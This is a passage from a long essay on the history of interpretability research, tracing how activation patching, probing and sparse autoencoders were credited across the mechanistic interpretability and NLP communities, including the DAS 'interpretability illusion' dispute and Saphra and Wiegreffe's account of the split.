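One defence of the new names is that they marked real differences in method. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives good evidence for some of these differences. Patching can run in either direction, and the direction affects what it finds. Suppose a model needs two components, A and B, to produce the right answer. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run doesn't recover the answer, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone in a clean run breaks the behaviour. If either component is enough by itself, restoring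 A recovers the answer, but corrupting A has no effect because B still works. Researchers therefore had a reason to distinguish one direction from the other by calling it "resample ablation".

Path patching can also distinguish two cases that look the same under ordinary patching of whole components. In the first, component A affects the output only through B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B reads A's signal and adjusts its strength.

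The defence fails for the basic operation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) say in a footnote to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that activation patching is also known as interchange intervention, and Wu and colleagues treat the terms as equivalent. "Causal tracing" caused further confusion because some authors used it for Meng's noise method and others for any patch from a clean run into a corrupted one. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend avoiding the name. Even where a new name is justified, a real difference from earlier work is a reason to cite that work and explain the difference. The forum post on causal scrubbing left out Geiger's papers and so did not explain how its method differed from theirs.

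### Credit after 2022

By September 2023 Nanda had moved away from the guide's account. In the abstract of their paper, Zhang and Nanda call patching a standard technique and cite only Vig for it. In the related-work section, they describe it as a variant of causal mediation analysis, list Geiger's 2020 paper among similar approaches, and credit Meng specifically with the version that uses noise.

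Zhang and Nanda also tested the older design by comparing Meng's noise with replacing a key word by a similar one, for which they cite Vig and a 2022 paper by Kevin Wang and colleagues. On factual prompts, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as word replacement did. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, they examined the heads that copy the answer from earlier in the text. With clean input, an average of 0.58 of these heads' attention went to the correct name. Word replacement preserved this pattern with the names reversed, but under noise the attention was split between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. They concluded that noise probably pushes a model into states that never occur in normal use, and recommended replacing words wherever possible.

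This comes close to a comparison citation in the strict sense, because the paper compares an approach from 2020 with a newer one and finds that the older one performs better. But the paper scales its results using Wang's method and does not calculate Vig's direct and indirect effects.

At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, made nearly the opposite choice. Their introduction cites the causal scrubbing post, a 2022 paper by Geiger and Meng's paper for activation patching. Vig appears only in the related-work section, in an alphabetical list of 22 works. Yet their definition of a component's effect is very close to Vig's:

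effect of n = L(model on clean prompt, with n set to its value on the other prompt) − L(model on clean prompt)

Here n is a component and L is the researcher's chosen measure of behaviour. This is the indirect effect, except that it subtracts where Vig divides. Kramár and colleagues cite Pearl and the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland for the mathematics, and Vig had also drawn on all three. Because they cite the formalism's original sources, a citation count would register almost nothing for the NLP paper that brought it to language models.

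Kramár and colleagues are more explicit about Geiger's work. They say it looks for high-level variables inside a network, whereas they want to know which low-level parts matter. Their own technique is a fast approximation to patching, which is useful because patching every neuron separately on a prompt of 1,024 tokens would take about 2.7 billion runs of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They acknowledge several earlier uses of similar formulas, including one by Nicola De Cao and colleagues that appeared at BlackboxNLP.

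Heimersheim and Nanda list 24 works that used variants of patching, starting with Vig's paper and two of Geiger's. The page for the ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) also lists Vig first. Heimersheim and Nanda cite Vig and Geiger mostly as background. They note that Geiger's group calls the run that receives the patch the "base", and they use the word in their tables, but they interpret results in terms of whether a component is necessary or sufficient. Their list also includes an October 2019 paper by Paul Soulos and colleagues, six months before Vig's and Geiger's, so the 2020 papers may not have been the first to use some form of patching.

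All three papers, and a fourth by Makelov and colleagues, name both Vig and Geiger. But Nanda co-wrote all four, so they are weak evidence about safety researchers in general. They may mainly show that one influential author read more of the older literature after 2022 and passed it on to collaborators.

Papers from 2025 and 2026 differ in how they credit activation patching. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) describes patching as "introduced in the mechanistic interpretability literature", which could easily lead a newcomer to think the MI community invented it. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) cites Vig only for applying it to bias, and cites two practical guides, Zhang and Nanda and Heimersheim and Nanda, for the procedure. Papers can end up citing such guides for the method instead of the original work, even when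 the guides credit that work.

The older name, causal mediation analysis, is also still used. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, presents patching as an application of causal mediation analysis, and Aaron Mueller and colleagues organised a survey of the field around that framework. Among safety researchers, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used the name in their 2025 discussion of arithmetic.

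### The "interpretability illusion"

By 2023 some researchers wanted to patch less than a whole component. If a model stores features as directions across many neurons, replacing every neuron in a layer changes too much at once. Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction such that patching only the part of the activation along it changes the output as intended. Makelov and colleagues argued that the method can find directions the model does not normally use.

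Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units. For any input x, the units hold x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network returns x. Only the third unit carries the input to the output, because the first has no connection to the output and the second is always 0.

If we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5, but only along the diagonal between the first and second units, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The third unit, which stores the input, still holds 1. The output changes because the patch uses variation in the disconnected first unit to switch on the dormant second unit. Anyone who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the patch had found where the network stores its input.

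Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Wang's earlier study had found that the task depends on attention heads and that the MLP in layer 8, a block of ordinary neurons, contributes little. But DAS found a direction in that block that seemed to carry the order of the names. Patching it removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name. When the researchers dropped the part of the direction that doesn't affect the block's output, the figure fell to 13.5%. In the same test on a direction in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, the figure fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. A figure above 100% means that the model on average comes to prefer the wrong name. They considered the residual stream direction faithful to the model's computation.

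Wu and colleagues rejected the word "illusion", arguing that such directions are facts about how networks represent information and that a good method should find them. They also applied the test to the third unit of the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the true carrier. Removing the disconnected part of that direction reduces the patched output from 5 to 1.8, so that unit also fails the test.

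That result depends on Wu and colleagues not restoring the direction's length after removing part of it, which shortens it. They say in a footnote that Makelov's code restores the length to one, and that this would make the direction look even more illusory. In fact it makes the direction look less illusory, because the patch gives 5 again. The patch also gives 5 for the diagonal direction, so the rescaled test can't be used to distinguish the two directions in a network this small.

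Wu and colleagues had stronger objections to the language-model experiments. Patching the suspicious direction in GPT-2 changed the answer only 4.2% of the time, which they took as a failure to find any relevant structure. They had seen accuracies of about 85% in their own work on another model. They also showed that the other measure, the share of the preference removed, can mislead. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the patch has removed half the preference without changing the answer. On factual prompts, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction might only insert the other answer.

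Makelov and colleagues had anticipated the complaint about measures. They argued that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component that reliably shifts the odds matters even if it cannot change the answer alone. GPT-2 favours the correct name in these sentences by about 33 to 1 on average, so removing 46.7% of that preference, measured in logarithms, would still leave odds of between 6 and 7 to 1. Their most telling evidence was a control in which they replaced the block's weights with random numbers and still found illusory directions. Because such directions appear even when the block has learned nothing, they are poor evidence of what it has learned. NLPI researchers had found much the same with probes on untrained networks.

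The two groups disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Wu and colleagues repeated the main experiment and got about 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the block, so they agreed with Makelov and colleagues that the block carries little or no usable information about the order of the names. The two groups still disagreed about whether DAS had misled anyone. Makelov and colleagues feared that researchers would trust a direction because patching it changed the output. Wu and colleagues replied that a stricter measure and a proper test set would have exposed the problem.

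An exchange like this is a stronger sign of contact than a background citation because each side had to understand the other's method. Makelov and colleagues had to run DAS, and Wu and colleagues had to reproduce their results and work through their algebra. Makelov and colleagues also recommended that anyone using DAS apply it to the residual stream and check its findings by other means.

The researchers were also in direct contact. Makelov and colleagues thanked Geiger for challenging their framing and for helping to write parts of the paper, and Wu and colleagues thanked Makelov and both co-authors for comments on the reply. When the original paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, as Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, its co-authors included Geiger, who had also co-written the reply.

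## Surveys and primers by safety researchers and by NLP researchers

Newcomers are more likely to learn where a method came from in a survey than from a dispute like the one over DAS. Between 2022 and 2024, two groups of safety researchers and two groups of NLP researchers wrote long guides to the internals of neural networks. All four guides cover probing, so comparing them can show whether the two communities were teaching the same history.

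### Two guides by safety researchers

Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 works in *Toward Transparent AI*. In a forum post announcing the survey, *A survey on over 300 works about interpretability in deep networks*, they said they had written it for the general AI community but with AI safety as the key focus. Casper, one of the four authors, later accused others of neglecting this literature. Casper had also worked in NLP, and the survey cites a 2020 study that probed dialogue models, which Casper wrote with Belinkov and others.

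The survey sorts methods by the part of the network they explain: weights, single neurons, subnetworks or internal representations. Within each part, it separates methods used during training from those used afterwards. Methods are not grouped by who invented them, which makes it easier to see the safety community's share of the work. Of the 21 subsections on methods, one is about circuits, and by Casper's count four contain substantial work from the safety community.

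The order also separates related work. In the subsection on using datasets to characterise neurons, Räuker and colleagues list papers by Vig's, Geiger's and Meng's groups together, as attempts to find where transformers store information. So a safety-side survey was citing the NLP pioneers of activation patching at about the time that Nanda's guide attributed the method to Meng. But the list doesn't show that all three groups were overwriting activations, because methods that perturb neurons are in a separate subsection.

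*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety: A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) had a narrower subject. Bereska and Gavves, both at the University of Amsterdam, wanted to give AI researchers and practitioners a structured introduction to mechanistic interpretability, because the accessible introductions were scattered across blogs and lists. They divide interpretability into four approaches. Behavioural work compares inputs with outputs, and attributional work measures how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Concept-based work looks for high-level ideas in a model's representations. Mechanistic work starts from neurons and connections and tries to build up an exact account of the computation. They then divide mechanistic methods into observing a model and intervening in it.

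This scheme classes most probing as concept-based work, which is close to mechanistic interpretability but separate from it. The introduction compares the field's history to psychology's move from behaviourism, which treated the mind as a black box, to cognitive neuroscience, and says that interpretability had relied mostly on black-box techniques. This leaves out much of the work of NLPI researchers, who had by then been training classifiers on internal activations for eight years. The methods chapter gives a fairer account, acknowledging that many observational methods are older than mechanistic interpretability and drawing on NLP papers about the limits of probes.

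### Two guides by NLP researchers

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) is a short technical introduction to models that generate text one token at a time. Earlier NLP surveys had concentrated on BERT and similar models, which read a whole text at once. Ferrando, Sarti and their colleagues came from universities in Barcelona and Groningen and from Meta's research laboratory.

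They divide the study of a prediction into two tasks, which they call localising behaviour and decoding. Suppose a model continues "A report about the Impressionists" with "has" instead of "have". Localising behaviour means finding which words or components caused that choice. Decoding means finding what information those components hold, such as whether the subject is singular. Both communities have worked on each task. Localisation includes circuit analysis and input attribution, which is widely used in NLPI, while decoding includes probing and sparse autoencoders.

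The primer describes everything in one notation, much of it taken from Anthropic's 2021 framework for transformer circuits. It writes activation patching as

f(x | do(fᶜ(x) = h))

This is the model's output on prompt x when the experimenter sets component c to h. The competing versions of patching differ mainly in where h comes from. It can be a list of zeros, or it can come from another prompt, an average over many prompts, or, as in Meng's work, the same prompt with noise added. In DAS, h differs from the original activation along only one direction. A footnote lists causal mediation analysis, causal tracing and interchange interventions as other names for activation patching, citing Vig, Meng and Geiger.

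The common notation also shows how the logit lens relates to probing. Ferrando and colleagues point out that one can think of the lens's token-scoring matrix as a probe with one class for every token in the vocabulary. Its weights come from training the model, whereas an ordinary probe learns its weights from labelled examples. The logit lens, which came from a forum, is thus closely related to a tool from NLP, and some of the known problems with probes are likely to affect it as well.

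Attention heads provide another link. In 2019 Clark and colleagues found that some heads in BERT attend mostly to the previous token. Anthropic's researchers later found that such heads form half of a mechanism for continuing repeated text. For example, a passage might mention "Mr Dursley" and later reach "Mr D". At the first mention, a previous-token head records at "urs" that the token before it was "D". At the second "D", an induction head attends to "urs", because it followed the earlier "D", and makes it a more likely prediction. The primer describes both findings in the same paragraph, which shows readers a continuity that neither literature shows on its own.

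Rai, Zhou and colleagues wrote *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) for beginners such as new doctoral students. They took their basic division of the field into features, circuits and universality (whether different models develop the same features and circuits) from Olah's 2020 article. In October 2025 they reorganised the review around research tasks. For a specific question, such as whether an activation records that the input is Python code, they recommend either training a probe or using Patchscopes, a technique that copies the activation into a second prompt designed to make the model describe it. Probes need training data, whereas Patchscopes needs no training but depends on a well-written prompt. For finding everything an activation contains, they recommend other tools, including the logit lens and sparse autoencoders.

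This organisation gives probing, the older method, more prominence. The chapter on techniques lists it second to last, under the heading "Others", but the chapter on tasks presents it as the first option for finding a particular feature.

Rai and colleagues also report that several researchers had publicly complained that many mechanistic studies were "not new" and overlooked earlier work and important baselines. They urge the MI community to make more use of related research from outside the field. They adopt Saphra and Wiegreffe's broad definition of mechanistic interpretability, which covers any work describing a model's internals and so includes most of NLPI.

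### Probing in all four guides

All four guides state that a model may not use the information a probe finds. The probe may also learn the task on its own, and John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to test for this. For example, a researcher might have a probe that identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy, then assign each word a random label and train the probe again. If it still reaches 92%, the probe is good at memorising, and most of its original score is weak evidence about the model.

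| Guide | Origin given for probing | A model may not use what a probe finds | A probe may learn the task itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Räuker and colleagues | None, but says most probing is of language models | Yes | Not mentioned, though it reports a call for rigorous controls |
| Bereska and Gavves | None, beyond saying that many observational methods predate the field | Yes | Yes, but says linear probes mostly avoid it |
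| Ferrando and colleagues | NLP in 2015, and separately computer vision in 2016 | Yes | Yes, with three remedies |
| Rai and colleagues | Linguistic research before mechanistic interpretability | Yes | Not mentioned in its passage on probing |

Only Ferrando and colleagues name the first probing papers, citing Arne Köhn's and Abhijeet Gupta's in NLP and Alain and Bengio's in computer vision. They also discuss probing's weaknesses most thoroughly. Besides control tasks, they describe a way to measure how much information a probe gains over a deliberately limited baseline, and a method by Elena Voita and Ivan Titov that scores a probe on both its accuracy and the effort it needs.

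Bereska and Gavves think the linear representation hypothesis largely solves the problem of probes that learn the task themselves. If models store features as directions, a simple linear probe should find any feature that is there. When only a complicated probe succeeds, the probe is presumably assembling the feature from other information. In their own example, researchers studying a model trained on the board game Othello needed a non-linear probe to read black and white pieces from its activations. Nanda and others then showed that a linear probe was enough if it was trained to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's. This supports the hypothesis, as Bereska and Gavves say, but it also shows that a linear probe can fail because the researcher chose the wrong labels, even when the model holds the relevant information.

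In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues published amnesic probing, a test of whether a model uses what a probe finds. Räuker and colleagues say that this work paired probing with experiments that manipulated the data. Ferrando and colleagues say that it used linear methods to erase a property from the representation and then checked whether the model's predictions changed. The second description is more useful to anyone who wants to repeat the test. This small discrepancy suggests that the two groups differed in how well they knew the probing literature.

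The guides connect contrast-consistent search to the probing literature better than *Discovering Latent Knowledge* does. Räuker and colleagues include the method in their subsection on probing and call it "contrastive probing", the name Casper preferred. Bereska and Gavves also treat it as a kind of probe, and Ferrando and colleagues list it with other recent probing studies. All three guides cite older probing research within a few lines of the method.

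The logit lens came from safety researchers' forums, and all three guides of 2024 cite nostalgebraist's post about it. Räuker and colleagues do not, although they cite papers by Mor Geva and other NLP researchers on reading a transformer's internal states as words. The guides differ more on the lens's weaknesses. Rai and colleagues report that on one model, BLOOM, it often returned the input token in more than half of the early layers. They warn that its results are only correlational, and that it finds only features the model uses directly to predict the next token. If a model is translating the French word "nourriture" as "food", the lens will probably show "food" but not that the input was French. Ferrando and colleagues also say that the lens can fail on some models. Bereska and Gavves describe later versions as extensions and do not say what was wrong with the original. These safety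 researchers were therefore less critical of the lens than the other two guides were, though they gave more detail on probing than Rai and colleagues did.

### Sparse autoencoders and the missing NLP papers

The safety guides cover NLP's work on sparse coding better than the NLP guides do. Before *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared, Räuker and colleagues had already cited Subramanian's 2018 paper on sparse, interpretable word embeddings in their discussion of disentanglement. Bereska and Gavves say that Yun and colleagues were the first to apply sparse dictionary learning to a language model.

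When Ferrando and colleagues introduce sparse autoencoders, they cite a 1997 neuroscience paper for dictionary learning and then Sharkey, Bricken and Cunningham, but not Subramanian or Yun. Rai and colleagues urge others to integrate earlier research, but their section on sparse autoencoders doesn't mention Subramanian or Yun either. A reader who learned the method from either NLP guide could easily conclude that language researchers first encountered it in 2022 or 2023.

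This pattern does not fit the simple version of the complaint, that MI researchers forget NLP papers which NLP researchers remember. Sparse coding of word embeddings was probably a minor topic even within NLP by 2024, and someone writing a guide to current transformers had little reason to look it up. NLP researchers could also lose track of their own field's work once a newer version became popular.

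### Citing a survey and citing the works inside it

Whether surveys change what other people cite is harder to establish, but the best evidence that they do is Belinkov's 2022 survey of probing. All four guides, including two by safety researchers, refer readers to it, mostly as a source on the limits of the method. Bereska and Gavves credit it with highlighting the worry that a probe's score reflects what the probe can learn. The same passage doesn't mention Hewitt and Liang, who had proposed a test for that problem three years before the survey was published. Safety researchers seem to have learned of NLPI's criticism of probes through the survey, but some of the credit for that criticism went to the survey instead of the original critics.

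A count of citations to ACL papers can depend on whether a paper cites a survey or the studies it covers. Suppose a laboratory paper cites one survey to introduce probing. If it cites Belinkov's, which appeared in an ACL journal, the count goes up by one. If it cites *Toward Transparent AI*, by Räuker and colleagues, the count does not change, although that survey's subsection on probing lists 13 studies of language models. If the paper cites those studies directly instead, the count could rise by several. The amount of reading behind the paper might be the same in all three cases. Bereska and Gavves also relied on a survey when they referred readers to Räuker and colleagues for a detailed account of methods that look inside networks.

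The 2022 survey *Toward Transparent AI* overlaps too little with what Anthropic cited a year later to show that it had any influence. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic named six groups that had applied sparse coding to language. The survey cites the paper by one of these groups, Subramanian's, but not the papers by Faruqui, Arora and Panigrahi that Anthropic cited. Anthropic's researchers must therefore have found at least half of the list elsewhere, and they may have found Subramanian's paper elsewhere too.

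Shared authors also make later cases hard to interpret. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has Casper as an author alongside researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If it cited *Toward Transparent AI*, that might be only because Casper knew his own survey, so the citation would not show what the laboratory researchers read.

### Two surveys from late 2026

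*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 survey of mechanistic interpretability, examines whether understanding how models work makes them safer. It cites all four guides with little comment, listing those by Bereska, Ferrando and Rai among the surveys it builds on and citing Räuker's for the field's connection to earlier interpretability research. One of its 27 authors, Belinda Li, is affiliated with both MIT and Anthropic.

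Barez and colleagues also cite the works covered in the guides. Their history names seven early studies that popularised probing, including the three that Ferrando and colleagues had identified as the first. They devote seven subsections to the method, including one each on control tasks, probe complexity and amnesic probing. Their account goes back well before NLPI, to a 1969 study by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of what particular networks could represent. They compare today's search for circuits with 1990s research that extracted simple rule-following machines, called finite state automata, from recurrent networks. In their overview of methods, they colour representative citations by publication status so readers can tell formally published papers from forum posts and other work without peer review.

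This does not show that MI researchers now cite NLPI without prompting, because several of the authors already knew the older literature. They include Saphra, who co-wrote the 2024 account of the split; Elazar, who invented amnesic probing; Geva; Ziyu Yao, a co-author of Rai's review; and Hassan Sajjad, who had surveyed research on single neurons in NLP models. Joint authorship is arguably a better sign of contact than a citation, since the two groups had to agree on a common history. But it leaves open what a team of only MI researchers would have written. The survey's main text is also more than 120 pages long, so it had room to cite nearly everyone, unlike a laboratory paper.

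Barez and colleagues say that scattered research communities increasingly converged under the term "mechanistic interpretability", and that much earlier work can now count as part of its history. This gives NLPI researchers the credit they had asked for, but under the other group's name. Barez et al. define mechanistic analysis more strictly than Rai and colleagues do, requiring it to engage with a model's internals and also support causal claims, usually through interventions. An ordinary probe qualifies only if someone tests the direction it finds by changing the activation, which excludes many early NLPI studies. Barez et al. cover Geiger's research on causal abstraction only briefly, although it uses interventions throughout, because they say it needs a different theoretical framework.

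*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, October 2026), an NLP survey from the University of Luxembourg, reviews 138 studies. It treats papers by Bricken, Cunningham and Templeton as the foundation of the subject, as any NLP survey of sparse autoencoders would now have to. Its introduction cites one precedent from earlier NLP work, a 2018 paper by Valentin Trifonov and colleagues on sparse sentence embeddings, which is not one of the six that Anthropic named in 2023.

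In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues draw more on the older tradition when they judge results. They say that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder to detect a known property should compare it with a supervised probe trained on the original activations. The choice of probe can change the result of that comparison. One 2025 study found that classifiers built on autoencoder features beat a baseline that used only the activation at the last token. When another study let the ordinary probes weigh the activations at every token, much of the autoencoder's apparent advantage disappeared. Lamsiyah and colleagues also report that some popular interpretability scores were similar for trained models and models with random weights. NLPI researchers had applied the same kind of control to probes.

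The largest gap Lamsiyah and colleagues report comes from a steering test, in which researchers edit a model's activations to make it answer in a chosen language. A simple method based on the difference between average activations scored 84.5 when applied directly to the model's residual stream and 42.3 when applied to autoencoder features. They caution against attributing the whole difference to the autoencoder, because the selected settings edited different layers, layer 20 in one case and 25 in the other.

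## "Mechanistic?": a 2024 account of the split

Rai and colleagues took their broad definition of mechanistic interpretability from *Mechanistic?*, which also gives a history of how the two communities separated. Saphra and Wiegreffe published it in November 2024 at BlackboxNLP, the NLP community's workshop, writing as insiders of that community but addressing both. They thank Olah, Nanda and Fazl Barez for discussion and feedback, alongside Belinkov and other NLP researchers. Leading MI researchers therefore had a chance to dispute the history before it was published, although being thanked does not mean that they agreed with it.

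### Four senses of one word

By 2024 many researchers were asking what made some interpretability work "mechanistic". Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, suspected that the answer was mainly the "authors' social network". Saphra and Wiegreffe found that the word was used in four senses.

In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic work finds causal mechanisms inside a network that explain at least part of the path from input to output. "Mechanistic?" gives the example of a model that reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". The model relies on induction heads, which work with previous-token heads to find what followed an earlier "A". In the broad technical sense, any description of a model's activations or weights counts as mechanistic. The narrow cultural sense covers all work by the MI community, and the broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research in AI, especially on language models.

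| Study | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's work on induction heads | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vig and colleagues' 2020 study of gender bias | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| An ACL paper that probes for parts of speech, without interventions | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| An ACL paper that tests only a model's inputs and outputs | No | No | No | Yes |

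Some researchers, including Geiger and Mueller, want an even stricter technical definition of "mechanistic" that requires explaining the complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads don't meet it, because a full explanation would also have to cover how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating two-token pattern and how attending to the earlier "B" leads it to predict another. Few people have adopted this definition, which excludes one of the MI community's best-known results.

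Saphra and Wiegreffe think the drift from the narrow technical sense to the broad one may have been inevitable. Anthropic's researchers defined their work as reverse engineering, which specifies no particular method, and reverse engineering a network requires looking inside it. This definition explains the cultural sense less well. In his 2022 guide, Nanda wrote that MI "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper by Meng and colleagues that he credited with the technique. MI researchers also went back to gradient-based attribution, which is closely related to the saliency maps that Olah had wanted to get away from.

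### New to vision, familiar in language

Olah has described a walk, shortly before leaving Google Brain, on which a senior colleague put off by saliency maps remarked that all interpretability was worthless. This led Olah to want a term that would persuade such sceptics to look again. In 2020 that mostly meant persuading people who worked on images. Saphra found that, among that year's papers at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, more than three times as many cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference.

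Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that circuit analysis was new and important in computer vision. But they argue that when Olah's group turned to language models in 2021, the MI community's goals and methods continued an existing field. NLP researchers had borrowed saliency maps only occasionally. They had mostly studied the geometry of representations, attention, probes and single neurons, all of which the MI community now studies too.

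"Mechanistic?" supports this by matching old methods and objections with new ones. After the word2vec embeddings appeared in 2013, researchers did arithmetic with words: subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Steering vectors, which change a model's output by adding a direction to its activations, rely on similar arithmetic. Critics soon noticed that many of the interesting properties of word embeddings did not predict how well a model performed a task, and that word frequency shaped the geometry more than meaning did. Researchers who compare the representations of today's models by their similarity face much the same problem.

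Research on single neurons followed a similar course. Between 2017 and 2020, NLP researchers linked individual neurons to sentiment, syntax and bias, and critics replied that a large model cannot be reduced to the sum of its parts. MI researchers ran into the same difficulty and made polysemanticity one of their main subjects.

This is good evidence that the two groups were working on the same problems, but it doesn't show that a given MI result had already been published. Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves say that the work on induction heads went beyond earlier studies. NLP researchers had described what individual heads do, while Anthropic's researchers explained how pairs of heads work together. The result excited the NLP community.

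### The complaints of 2023 and 2024

MI researchers began submitting work to academic conferences in 2023, after several years of publishing mainly on forums. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, this mostly made the differences between the two communities more visible, and NLP researchers complained on social media.

The most specific complaint was about *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which aimed to read and control high-level properties such as honesty through a model's representations and described this as an "emerging area". Belinkov called the work important but regretted that it "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. Saphra and Wiegreffe say the neglected work included direct precedents and better baselines. If so, the omission mattered for the results as well as for credit, because comparing a new method with a weak alternative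 can make it look stronger than it is.

The other posts vary a good deal in what they allege:

- Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".
- Yoav Artzi compared a finding to an example in a 2014 paper on word embeddings. Artzi thought that current models probably did the same thing much better, but that the ability was likely not new.
- Shauli Ravfogel wrote that earlier researchers had published many of the claims in a post about an autoencoder, and suspected that many of the findings did not need the autoencoder at all.
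- Michael Saxon complained that many people studying language models did not engage meaningfully with ACL papers. But Saxon also blamed policies that made it harder for junior researchers to circulate and publicise work before publication.
- In 2024 Tim Davidson described the MI community as rediscovering manifolds, curved surfaces on which a model's representations may lie, and recommended an earlier researcher's work so that people could "skip some steps".

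Saxon's post is useful because it puts part of the responsibility on NLP's own institutions. Saphra and Wiegreffe say the ACL's preprint policy discouraged MI researchers from submitting. The ACL has since dropped that policy.

Saphra and Wiegreffe selected these six posts to illustrate a mood, so we can't tell from them how common the omissions were. Most are also too short to check. Ravfogel, for instance, does not list which claims had appeared where. Even Belinkov's complaint only partly fits the story of two communities. Zou and colleagues call their approach "top-down" and credit cognitive neuroscience as its inspiration. One of them, Dan Hendrycks, later accused MI of being reductionist, a charge that Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues reject in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025). Belinkov's complaint is therefore better evidence of a gap between NLP and AI safety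 researchers in general than between NLP and Olah's followers.

Saphra and Wiegreffe also say that the popular MI tutorials and guides newcomers read often begin their account of language-model research in 2021 or 2022, which would leave out most of the probing literature. Their three examples are a podcast interview with Nanda, Nanda's annotated list of favourite papers and a reading list on GitHub. Two of the three come from Nanda, and a list of favourite papers need not cover the field's history. The review by Bereska and Gavves, also published in 2024, did however direct readers to older work on probes.

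### Signs of unity

Saphra and Wiegreffe saw the groups starting to move closer together. Some academics with links to the MI community had promoted tools from linguistics and cognitive science, and organizers of MI meetings often invited established NLP interpretability researchers to speak. MI researchers were also trying to publish at general machine-learning conferences, but this effort had not extended to the NLP tracks and workshops on interpretability, as Nanda conceded at a BlackboxNLP panel in 2023.

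There had been some contact in the other direction before the complaints. Catherine Olsson, lead author of the induction-heads study, gave an invited talk at BlackboxNLP 2022, whose organisers included Saphra and Wiegreffe (Bastings, Belinkov and colleagues, 2022).

NLP researchers had meanwhile begun to call their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this largely to incentives, since the label could help researchers attract money and students. Charities associated with effective altruism had granted millions of dollars for MI research. At some elite universities, student societies discussed it over free meals. When Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech asked people who had not yet started a PhD which area excited them most, they overwhelmingly answered mechanistic interpretability.

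A shared label is weak evidence that two groups read each other's work, since a researcher can relabel a probing paper without changing its references. Saphra and Wiegreffe warned that the common name "masks a deep division" and that the two groups still duplicated each other's work. They also doubted that the MI community's resources would last, because some people in the alignment community already questioned whether MI reduced the risk of catastrophe. If that view prevailed, many researchers and some of the funding might leave.

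### How well the evidence supports the division

Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers by their lead authors' background and count someone with close ties to the ACL as NLPI. People who regularly appear at ACL venues are therefore more likely to be classed as NLPI, which makes it less surprising that MI researchers seldom appear there. Part of the separation follows from how the categories are defined, but the finding is still informative because someone could enter through the alignment forums and later publish at ACL conferences.

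Collaborations are also hard to place. Saphra and Wiegreffe give six examples of MI's continuing work on circuits, and Belinkov, who made the sharpest complaint about safety researchers' reading, co-wrote two of them.

In the slides for the BlackboxNLP talk, Saphra and Wiegreffe also describe MI as research by people who say they do MI, and the audience was asked to raise their hands for each community. By this definition, an NLP researcher who adopts the label for its funding would count as MI, even though their background would place them in NLPI. If more NLP researchers adopted the label, the MI community would appear to cite more NLP work even if nobody who came from the forums had changed their citation habits.

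The paper's only citation count, Saphra's comparison of vision and language at ICML, does not measure how often the two interpretability communities cite each other. The reference lists allow a small check for sparse coding. Saphra and Wiegreffe list seven NLP works to show that the subject had long interested their community. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had named six groups a year earlier, and the lists share two papers, by Subramanian's and Panigrahi's groups. Saphra and Wiegreffe do not mention that Anthropic had cited either paper, so a reader of *Mechanistic?* would underestimate how much of the older literature on this topic the MI community had acknowledged.

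### Reception in 2025 and 2026

Most later authors took up the question of what "mechanistic" means. Williams and colleagues, philosophers and computer scientists at the University of Copenhagen, note the narrow cultural sense but choose a broader one that includes earlier and parallel work in NLP and computer vision, as well as older explainable AI research with similar aims. They still require a mechanistic explanation to be causal. As in biology, it must show how the organised activities of parts produce a phenomenon. Under this definition, work can count as mechanistic whatever the researcher's background, but a probe alone would not be enough.

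*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites Saphra and Wiegreffe, then gives its own strict definition. Among other requirements, explanations must be falsifiable and cover the causal process from end to end, which is close to the sense that would exclude induction heads. Barez and colleagues also define the term strictly, and they cite *Mechanistic?* as evidence that the field uses its basic terms inconsistently. Researchers can adopt any of these definitions without reading more of the older literature.

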